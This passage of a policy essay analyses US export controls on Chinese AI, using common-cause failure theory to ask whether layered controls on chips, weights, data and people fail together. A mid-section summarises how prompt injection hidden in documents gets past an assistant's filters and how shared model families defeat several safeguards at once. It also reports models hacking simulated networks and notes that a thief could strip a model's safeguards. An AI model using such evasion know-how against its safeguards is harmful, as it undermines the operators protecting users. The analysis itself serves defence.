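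He was wrong if he meant specific secrets, but right about the risk of getting caught. The evidence against him was files, logs and slides. Someone who remembers which of ten training methods worked and explains it to a new employer in Shanghai leaves no such evidence. Many people can also do this lawfully. Wu Yonghui left Google after about 17 years and joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its AI research, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. Changing employers is legal, and nobody has accused either of them of taking anything.

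### Are people the main channel?

The best evidence on who builds Chinese models comes from studies of DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public database that links researchers to the institutions named on their publications, to look up everyone credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 people whose careers they could trace, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had any American affiliation, and 31 of those had it for a single year.

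The authors repeated the exercise this year for seven papers. Of the 271 people with known careers, 145 (53.5 percent) had been only at Chinese institutions, according to the Hoover Institution (2026), which published both studies. Another 80 (about 30 percent) had an American affiliation at some point.

Given those figures, it is hard to argue that DeepSeek depends on people trained in the United States. But its most important staff look more international than the rest. Only 10 of the 31 researchers who worked on all seven papers had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions, so up to 21 had been abroad. The full list also includes people who labeled data or handled business and compliance, whose careers are weak evidence of where the company's technical ideas came from.

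The database also contains errors. The 2025 study lists Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he has no known American job. It also lists DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and at Otsuka, a drug company. These are probably other people with the same names, in which case the study overstates DeepSeek's foreign ties. But OpenAlex would miss someone who took a degree abroad without publishing anything.

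Zegart and Johnston worry that America trains researchers who then leave. In the 2026 data, 70.3 percent of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. That figure doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return home in general, because the sample contains only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, and most of them were likely to be in China anyway.

The Carnegie Endowment started with people in the United States and found the opposite pattern. It followed 100 leading AI researchers who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them were still at American institutions in 2025. The American industry relies heavily on people like them. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47 percent had first degrees from China, up from 29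 percent three years earlier. Of everyone in the top fifth, 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China.

Chinese developers also produce their own ideas. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan described a method that DeepSeek invented to cut the computing and memory its models need, which Zhipu has since adopted, and a different method that Moonshot developed. American developers can read about both in published papers.

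This suggests that skilled people are essential to China's progress but that China trains most of them itself. How much they learn from former employees of American companies is unknown, because no data source, including OpenAlex, records what people say in meetings. One person with detailed knowledge could matter more than a hundred ordinary hires.

### What the controls cost

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, shows what can happen when the government looks for a few thieves among many useful people. It was meant to catch economic spies, but it led to a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin, many over undisclosed ties to China.

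*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the addresses on scientific papers to track Chinese-born scientists who left the United States. Departures rose by about 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. In the paper's survey of 1,304 Chinese American scientists at American universities, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving.

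The initiative probably wasn't the only cause. The pandemic fell in the same years, and Chinese universities were offering better pay and laboratories. People who felt threatened may also have been more likely to answer the survey. But even a modest effect would work against the policy's purpose, because an experienced scientist who moves to China takes far more know-how than most thieves could steal.

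By Carnegie's figures, if the United States had turned away all 100 of those researchers, it would have kept at most 13 from later taking American experience elsewhere and lost the work of the other 87. Many of the 87 would presumably have worked for Chinese companies or universities instead. For a visa rule to do more good than harm, officers would have to identify the 13 quite accurately, years in advance.

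These losses also differ from those caused by chip controls. Nvidia can sell an American customer a chip that it doesn't sell to China, but no one automatically takes the place of a researcher who doesn't come to the United States.

### The best case for controlling know-how

Documents rarely contain everything a skilled person knows. Philosophers call the rest tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by working with someone who has it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no one he met had succeeded using only published descriptions. Every laboratory that got one working had been in contact with people who had already built one.

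Training a very large model seems to require some skill of the same kind. Engineers have to recognize why a run is going wrong and decide whether to stop it, while each day of training uses a great deal of computing power. If a rival has to learn this by trial and error, slowing the movement of experienced people would delay that rival.

Ding's difficulties fit this argument. He had thousands of pages of documents but lacked the colleagues who had built the system. A recruiter relayed one company's worry that Google's systems were so specialized that its employees might not adapt well elsewhere. One Chinese investor later turned him down because his pitch left out too many technical details.

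Some valuable knowledge, by contrast, is easy to put into words, and only a few people have all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer tests 20 ideas at large scale, at $5 million each, and two of them work. An employee who remembers which two can save a new employer the $90 million it would have spent on the other 18. The saving is mostly computing power, so a company short of chips has the most to gain from such a hire. Chip controls therefore make this knowledge more valuable to Chinese developers, and protecting the knowledge makes chip controls more effective.

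In the worked example with invented odds, too, a small loss of know-how would hurt the rival more than perfect security for the weights. If personnel controls cut the rival's chance of training a model with its own know-how from 0.8 to 0.7, its overall chance of running or training one would fall from 0.60 to 0.72 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.55. Ending weight theft entirely lowered it only to 0.58.

The United States has once used a personnel control to considerable effect, in October 2022, when BIS barred Americans and green-card holders from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a license. Within days, American equipment suppliers withdrew their staff from YMTC, a leading Chinese memory-chip maker. The rule could work because Chinese factories relied on foreign engineers to install and maintain machines that only a few companies make. BIS has no equally broad rule for Americans who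 help train AI models in China, and one would accomplish less. DeepSeek and Alibaba already have teams that have trained several generations of large models, so they don't depend on a small group of foreigners. The tacit-knowledge argument is stronger for a country or criminal group with no AI industry of its own.

Employers can protect the few most valuable details more precisely than a visa officer can. They can limit who sees the results of the largest experiments, which also limits the damage one disloyal insider can do. They can also pay departing staff to wait before starting elsewhere. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some employees in Britain to such terms for up to a year, by which time much of what they remember is out of date. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't allow employers to enforce such agreements.

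## How much protection is lost when layers fail together?

When Linwei Ding took Google's files, he already had a work laptop, access to the documents and a good reason to read them. Because he was an employee, several barriers that would have slowed an outsider did nothing to stop him. Multiplying the chances of getting past each barrier, as if they were independent, would have made Google seem much safer than it was.

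Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, defines it as two or more components being out of action at about the same time, directly because of a shared cause. Three backup pumps are little help if one flood can stop them all. The manual has a separate treatment for cascades, in which one component's failure brings down the next, because engineers can usually include those in their diagrams.

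It also describes three ways that one cause can affect several components. They may share equipment or an input, they may be in the same place, or the same people may have designed, installed or maintained them. Controls on technology can be linked in similar ways. For example, two layers might use the same list of banned companies or rely on the same officials to check it.

### The beta-factor model

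Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, offered a simple way to put a number on the problem. The beta-factor model splits each component's failures into two parts. A share, β, comes from a cause that disables every component in the group, and the rest are independent. For controls, a layer "fails" when it lets a rival through. If each of n layers fails with probability q, then approximately:

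chance that all n fail = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, they all fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. If β is 10 percent, the common cause alone defeats all three 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. Each layer also fails independently 9 percent of the time, which adds 0.09³, or 0.07 percent. The total is about 1.1 percent, roughly ten times the figure for independent layers.

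| Number of layers | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

With β at 10 percent, a fourth layer lowers the rival's chance only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent, because the common cause defeats the new layer too. A fourth layer that the common cause does not affect lowers it to 0.11 percent. Even if that layer failed half of the time, it would lower the rival's chance to 0.54 percent and so protect better than a much stronger layer with the same weakness as the others.

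Assuming independence understates the joint failure rate by a larger factor as the layers become more reliable. If each of the three layers fails 1 percent of the time, multiplication gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. With β still at 10 percent, the true rate is about one in a thousand.

The model is crude. It assumes that a common cause disables every component at once, according to PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model*. The US nuclear regulator's risk models now use the alpha-factor model instead, according to Idaho National Laboratory. That method also allows for causes that disable only some components. Nuclear analysts use records of past failures to estimate what share have a common cause, but nobody has a comparable record for AI controls. The 10 percent used here is therefore an illustration, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

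### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Programmers once hoped to make software failures independent through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Swedish railways and the Airbus A310 used pairs of such programs and compared their outputs. The method's promised reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

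Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same one million cases and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

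Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 joint failures, a tenth as many.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so they didn't come from one teacher or one group of friends. The most experienced real-time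 programmer also made some of them.

The extra versions still helped a lot, but far less than they would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's tables imply that an average program failed on about 702 of the million cases, while in an average group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37. Multiplying failure rates as if the failures were independent would have given about 1. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

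The students' programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other problems. Littlewood and colleagues report that later experiments also found versions failing together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The result is less certain to apply to export controls than to other programs. But the experiment does show that using separate teams who never talk to each other isn't enough to make failures independent.

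### Hard cases are hard for everyone

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why this happens. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

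chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what multiplication predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so separately written versions will almost always fail together more often than multiplication predicts. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

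The same reasoning applies to layers of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three layers each screen for buyers hiding a Chinese parent company. Nine in ten attempts are clumsy, and each layer misses 5 percent of those. The rest use convincing front companies with real staff and business, and each layer misses 55 percent of those. Each layer therefore misses 10 percent of all attempts (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55).

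The chance that an attempt gets past two of these layers is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25 percent, rather than 1 percent. For all three it is about 1.7 percent, rather than 0.1 percent. This happens even though no flood or shared list links the layers and each layer judges every attempt separately. About 99 percent of the attempts that get past all three are by the convincing front companies. Adding more layers of the same kind would mostly stop clumsy attempts that were already failing.

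### Layers that miss different things

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when teams must use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes:

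chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In theory, deliberately different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

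For example, a check on who owns a buyer might miss 2 percent of front companies but 18 percent of shipments with false labels. A cargo inspection might do the reverse. If smugglers use the two tricks equally often, each layer misses 10 percent overall, but either trick gets past both layers 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36 percent of the time. The rate is 1 percent for two independent layers and 3.25 percent for the two layers that both often missed front companies.

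This is also why the two layers that perform best alone may not be the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make this point about systems that detect intruders on a computer network. The best pair depends on which attacks each system misses, but published tests often report only an average over all attacks. Similarly, a customer check's overall success rate would not show whether a second check adds much.

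### An opponent who looks for the shared weakness

Unlike a flood, a rival can study the layers and look for something that defeats them all. Some security engineers therefore conclude that probabilities don't apply to deliberate attacks, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that they do, because the defender still doesn't know who will attack, when, or with what method. They accept that attacks differ from accidents in one important way: intruders who find a hole may use it repeatedly until someone closes it.

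This can make an average very misleading. In the example with three layers, attempts got through 1.7 percent of the time because only one in ten used a convincing front company. If rivals notice that this method works best and use it every time, they succeed 17 percent of the time (0.55³), even though the layers haven't changed. Each layer would still miss only 10 percent of the old mix of attempts, and someone who assumed the layers fail independently would have used that figure to predict a success rate of 0.1 percent.

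The ownership check and the cargo inspection hold up better. Each trick succeeds 0.36 percent of the time, so a rival gains nothing by switching between them. This protection lasts only until somebody finds a third trick that both layers miss, and the defender may not be the first to think of it.

Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's root servers to show that how much protection extra servers give depends on the type of attack. These computers hold the top level of the internet's address book. There were 13, spread around the world, and any one could keep the service going. A fire at one site barely changes the chance of a fire at another, so having 13 gives excellent protection against fires. Physically attacking all the buildings would take close to 13 times the effort of attacking one. But an attacker who has taken over thousands of other people's computers can flood all the servers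 with traffic at once, and one who finds a flaw in software the servers share can break into one and then the others with little extra work. If an attacker can corrupt the whole system through any single server, having 13 makes it less secure, just as extra copies of model weights give a thief more places to try.

Defenders can make layers less likely to fail together in three ways. The first, which Littlewood and Strigini call separation, is to give each layer its own staff, equipment and information. At best, the layers then fail independently. "Forced diversity" also requires the layers to use different methods, in the hope that they will have different weaknesses. With "tailored diversity", the defender works out what is most likely to get past the existing layers and makes the next one especially strong against it. This can make joint failures rarer than they would be if the layers were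 independent, but the defender has to know how the existing layers fail.

### The same arithmetic inside an AI system

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) apply the product rule to an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. They give each safeguard an invented probability of stopping each kind of attack, then add the safeguards one at a time. Their simulation closely matches the formula, but it also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so it can't test that assumption.

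Three safeguards combine well against a user who types instructions meant to make the model misbehave. The model refuses 60 percent of these attempts, a filter on questions stops 70 percent, and a filter on answers stops 50 percent, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6 percent of attempts get past all three.

The results are very different when the instructions are hidden in a document that the assistant reads. The model alone lets 80 percent of these attacks through, and adding the filter on questions lowers this only to 76 percent, because that filter doesn't check the document. The filter on answers brings it down to 42 percent. The figure falls to 4.2 percent only when a separate model with no permissions reads untrusted documents and passes on a summary. When a user asks for files they aren't allowed to see, the model and both filters stop none of these requests. Only a check on access to each document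 works, and it lets 2 percent through.

A safeguard that cannot detect an attack leaves the attacker's chance of success unchanged, however well it works against other attacks. The two filters also wrongly block 4.9 percent of ordinary requests, so a layer that adds little protection can still disrupt legitimate use.

Darapaneni and colleagues give three reasons why even these figures could be too optimistic. The same trick can defeat several safeguards if they are built from the same family of models. Two filters that can't read a language will both miss an attack written in it. And an attacker who gets harmful instructions into the summary can reach the model that does have permissions, which undoes the separation. The first problem may become more common in software generally. Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and people have begun experimenting with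 N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If the same model writes every version, the versions may share mistakes, as the 27 students' versions did.

### Three questions to ask about two layers

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't establish that the components of an extremely reliable system fail independently, because failures are too rare to observe. Controls on technology fail much more often than aircraft software, but many of their failures go unnoticed. Looking for signs that two layers are linked is easier than proving that they aren't.

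The defender can look for a single change that would stop both layers from working by listing everything each layer needs, such as a legal power, a budget, a company's records or a list of names. Anything on both lists is a possible common cause of failure. The lists should include people, because staff who designed or ran both layers may have made the same wrong assumption in each.

Getting past one layer can make a second much easier for a rival to get past than it would be for someone starting from nothing. A front company that has satisfied a chip seller can show the same paperwork to a cloud provider. A bribed employee may be able to switch off an alarm as well as open a door.

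Two layers are independent only if the second works as well against attempts that the first missed as against those it caught. Suppose that each layer misses 10 percent of all attempts, but the second misses 40 percent of those that got past the first. Together they then miss 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 percent of attempts, four times the 1 percent expected if they were independent. An agency could estimate the 40 percent by taking smuggling cases that it knows got past one check and counting how many another check also missed. The estimate would probably be too low, since a case that every layer missed may never come to light. The agency could avoid this problem by sending fake orders through the system and counting how many get past each layer and how many get past both.

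## Which layers of the current regime are independent?

The six layers rely on some of the same things, including White House policy toward China, BIS staff, Nvidia's checks on its customers and ordinary computer security. A failure in any of these could weaken several layers at once, though each affects a different set.

### The truce with China

In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to close an old gap in the Entity List, its blacklist. A blacklisted company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and American sellers could supply it because the subsidiary wasn't listed. According to the Federal Register (2025), the rule extends the restrictions to any company that is at least half owned by blacklisted ones. BIS adds their stakes together, so two blacklisted owners with 25 percent each are enough.

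The rule had been in effect for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after the United States and China agreed on a trade truce. China suspended its near-total ban on sending the United States gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with possible military uses, along with its stricter checks on graphite. It has also suspended a ban on selling items with military uses to 16 American entities.

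Under the terms of BIS's suspension, the Affiliates Rule would have returned automatically in November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents the extension as part of the truce. China also extended its suspension for the 16 entities by two months, under an agreement reached in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Its suspension of the minerals ban now runs to January 27 (王, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). The similar dates suggest that both governments are using these controls to bargain.

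Because of the suspension, the Commerce Department's November 23 blacklisting of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, did not automatically cover companies that Megaspeed owns. A seller who filled an order knowing it was really for Megaspeed would still break the rules, but the government would have to show that the seller knew.

The suspension has less effect on AI chip sales to Chinese buyers, because BIS already looks at where a buyer's ultimate parent company is based. It matters more for blacklisted companies based elsewhere and for goods outside the AI chip rules. BIS estimated that it would receive 245 fewer license applications in the first year, equal to about 7 percent of the roughly 3,600 licenses a year it had been approving for exports to China, though the rule would probably also have stopped some sales for which nobody would have applied for a license.

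Despite the truce, the administration tightened one control in the same month that it loosened another. BIS released its rule on remote access six days after the extended suspension began. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed.

Even so, a president who wanted a deal with China could relax the controls on chips, rented computing and student visas within weeks. A deal would not make it easier to steal weights from a company's network.

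### One agency for chips, clouds and deemed exports

BIS decides license applications for chips, for data centers with Chinese customers and for foreign employees who need controlled technology. It also investigates violations of all three sets of rules.

Its licensing was already slow, averaging 62 days in 2025, before the November rule required licenses for most chip sales to five countries and for many existing data centers. Those data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. At the 2025 average, an operator would have to apply by December 17, 2026, to get an answer in time.

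A small increase in work can cause a large delay when an agency is already near capacity. Suppose BIS can decide 100 applications a week and receives 95. If a new rule brings in 20 more a week, the queue grows by 15 a week, and after 20 weeks it holds 300 applications, or three weeks' work. An application for a foreign engineer then waits behind applications for data centers, unless BIS gives each kind its own staff.

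Slow licensing doesn't give a rival access to controlled products, however, because the seller can't ship until BIS decides. Exporters bear the cost of the delay. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary critical of the controls, cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82 percent of the firms with delayed products said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order.

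Unlike a shortage of licensing officers, a shortage of investigators lets goods through without anyone checking the buyer. If BIS moves investigators from smuggled chips to hidden cloud customers, it strengthens the controls on cloud access but weakens those on chips. A shortage of investigators is therefore a more serious common cause of failure than a shortage of licensing officers.

Congress seems willing to give BIS more money. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes a bipartisan outcry over proposed cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names BIS among the trade agencies the committee wants to support with "targeted investments".

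Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is focusing more on enforcement and engaging less with industry. That could backfire, because sellers and cloud companies are the first to check customers, and they will make more mistakes if they misunderstand a complicated new rule.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, which is unusual. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan. Other parts of the government can evidently act when BIS doesn't, so rulemaking depends a little less on one agency. But BIS still has to process the licenses and find the violations.

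Another agency can also take over an investigation. Grunewald reports that the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials working on it.

BIS is much less involved in the other layers. The Justice Department runs the rule on bulk personal data, the State Department screens visas, and AI companies guard their own weights and choose their own customers.

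### One seller and one buyer on two routes

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Grunewald. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that it also smuggled some into China, which Megaspeed denies.

Both routes had the same first barrier, Nvidia's decision whether to accept Megaspeed as a customer. Nvidia accepted it and also made it an official cloud partner, a public endorsement that may have reassured other companies.

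Megaspeed's ownership also affected both routes. The company was once a subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company and later separated from it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as CEO of Nvidia*. Without a Chinese parent, it could buy the chips freely, even though Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. If the rules had still treated Megaspeed as Chinese, it would have needed a license to buy the chips, whether it meant to rent them out or smuggle them.

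When the US government wanted to know where Megaspeed's chips were, Nvidia did the audit. At first it could not find about 50,000 of them, though it later said it had identified "substantially" all. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. An audit by the seller is a weak second check, because the seller is reviewing its own decision to sell and could lose a large customer.

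The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence agencies had concluded that a Megaspeed executive was passing information to Beijing. She has since left the company.

The Chinese government calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or its own secrets had been compromised, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), an article attributed to the Associated Press. I have not verified that this article exists or that its claims are true.

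President Trump said the FBI was investigating, and Singapore is looking into the smuggling claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission has reportedly opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia misled investors (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Megaspeed has promised to cooperate and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, the day Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed. Nvidia said "senior levels of the United States government" had given the board input, and Trump took credit for the decision. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

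The allegation matters for the controls because Huang had lobbied to loosen them, and had won Trump's approval in January to sell H200s to China. If it is true, Beijing had a source close to both the main seller of AI chips and one of that seller's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Even if it is false, the two layers are not independent, because Nvidia vets the buyers on both routes.

The same link can strengthen both layers at once. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would cut off both smugglers and rental companies. But data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and some of those chips could end up with smugglers.

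Nvidia has set up a board committee on export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. It also announced a larger export control program just before Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). These steps may improve Nvidia's checks, but they don't add a check by anyone else.

### Hacking by AI systems

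On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to the institute, the network had stronger security than the one a model first beat in April, and its designers had not planted a way in.

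GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate on this network were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding all 12 times. But the test was run with the model's safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore poor evidence of how often the model would beat an alert security team.

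The result still matters for RAND's security levels, which depend partly on what an attack costs. If AI cut that cost tenfold, a level 4 attack would cost about as much as a level 3 attack does now, and some criminal groups could afford operations that are now practical only for governments. These groups would still need time and access, so the effect would probably be smaller.

Cheaper hacking would weaken several layers at once:

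- **Model weights** are a file on a company's network.
- **Access to models** depends on accounts, and an imitator could use an honest customer's account after stealing the password.
- **Private training data** sits on suppliers' systems, as the breach at Mercor showed.
- **Know-how** is partly written down in code and internal documents.

Hacking is much less useful for getting a truckload of servers through customs or passing a visa interview. A hacker could break into a cloud provider and use its chips without paying, but the provider would probably notice if thousands of chips were busy for weeks.

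One theft could also make later thefts easier. The public versions of these models have safeguards against use in hacking, but a thief with the weights could remove most of those safeguards and use the model to attack other companies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's cybersecurity agency says organizations must reassess their resilience now. Defenders can use the same models to find their weaknesses before attackers do, so the balance between them will depend partly on how fast each company fixes what it finds.

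### Weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

AI controls use cryptography to hide data sent between computers, help confirm who is logging in, and show that a software update came from its maker. Controls that look different, such as a staff login and an encrypted link between data centers, may therefore depend on the same algorithm. Nobody outside the small group that knows the details of the new findings can say which controls they affect, but a company can check which of its own controls use the same algorithm.

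The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Barriers can evidently share a flaw for years without anyone knowing, so if they have never failed together, that is only weak evidence that they are independent.

The recommended fix is to switch to the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but have moved the completion date to the first half of 2027 and will switch critical systems first.

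Switching algorithms protects only new messages. Anyone who recorded traffic that used an affected algorithm might still be able to decrypt it later. Stolen weights lose much of their value within months, but a chip design or a customer list could stay useful for longer.

The findings themselves are now worth stealing. Two companies hold them, and outside reviewers reportedly rate the security of both at or just below RAND's level 3. Both say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

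### Which pairs are nearly independent?

The table gives a rough judgment of how much each cause could weaken each layer. "Strong" means the cause alone could remove most of the layer's protection.

| Layer | Bargaining with China | BIS staff | Nvidia's checks | Hacking and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Remote access | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
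| Model weights | Weak | None | Weak | Strong |
| Access to models | Weak | Weak | None | Strong |
| Data | Moderate | None | None | Strong for private data |
| People | Moderate | Moderate | None | Moderate |

**Chips and remote access** are the least independent pair, but the consequences are less simple than for barriers in sequence, because smuggling and renting are alternatives. In the earlier invented example, smuggling had a 0.3 chance of success and renting 0.5. If they are independent, at least one works 65 percent of the time and both work 15 percent. If smuggling works only when renting does, at least one works 50 percent of the time and both work 30 percent.

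The link therefore makes success less likely for a rival that needs only one source of chips, but twice as likely for a rival that needs both sources to get enough chips for a large training run.

**Weights, access to models and private data** also form a group, because they all rely on computer security and often on the same company's security team. But they don't always fail together. For example, the contractors who got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview never reached its weights.

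Controls on chips and controls on model weights are close to independent. A trade deal could give China many more chips without exposing any model, and a hacker who steals a model gets no chips. A rival that wants to run a stolen model for millions of people needs both, so multiplying the odds of getting past each control is a reasonable approximation of its chances. The approximation doesn't work for a small group that needs only a few dozen chips. Chip controls and account checks are similarly independent, and a company that imitates a model usually has to get past both.

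The **people** layer is harder to classify because it has several parts. Visa rules change with relations with China, deemed-export controls depend on BIS, and trade-secret cases depend on prosecutors and judges. One disloyal employee can also get past barriers in three layers (people, weights and private data), because someone like Linwei Ding can remember what he learned and may have access to valuable files.

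The six layers therefore behave more like two main groups, one for computing and one for digital secrets, with people partly connected to both. Most rivals that need both computing and digital secrets face two fairly independent obstacles. Another BIS rule on chips would strengthen the computing group without creating a third group.

### A design that claims independence

Baker and colleagues designed their plan for verifying international agreements on AI to avoid this problem. Three of its six "largely independent" layers are technical, and three rely on people. In two of the technical layers, devices attached to the chips either read the data passing between chips or measure things such as power use.

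The plan's appendix acknowledges that all three technical layers depend on trustworthy hardware and software, from the chip up to the program that does the checking. A country trying to cheat may control many of the suppliers. Even a certified Intel security component was broken in 2020 by a graduate student with a laptop.

A flaw in a chip is also hard to repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The plan therefore also uses attached devices, which inspectors can buy from suppliers they trust. But inspectors may want to rerun some of a country's calculations on the same kind of chip the country uses, and a hidden flaw in that chip could undermine two layers. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on other hardware as a check.

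The layers are least independent for finding a secret data center. The chip layer relies on chips that block forbidden work, which helps only if someone first finds the factories that make ordinary chips, and perhaps the older data centers that already use them. Baker and colleagues expect that search to depend largely on people and satellite images, so they call the chip layer only partly redundant here.

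The three layers that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and spying) also share a weakness. All of them work better when many people know about a violation, so a government that keeps the group small makes all three less effective at once. OpenAI listed 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 5 percent with 300 people (0.99³⁰⁰) and 74 percent with 30 carefully chosen people.

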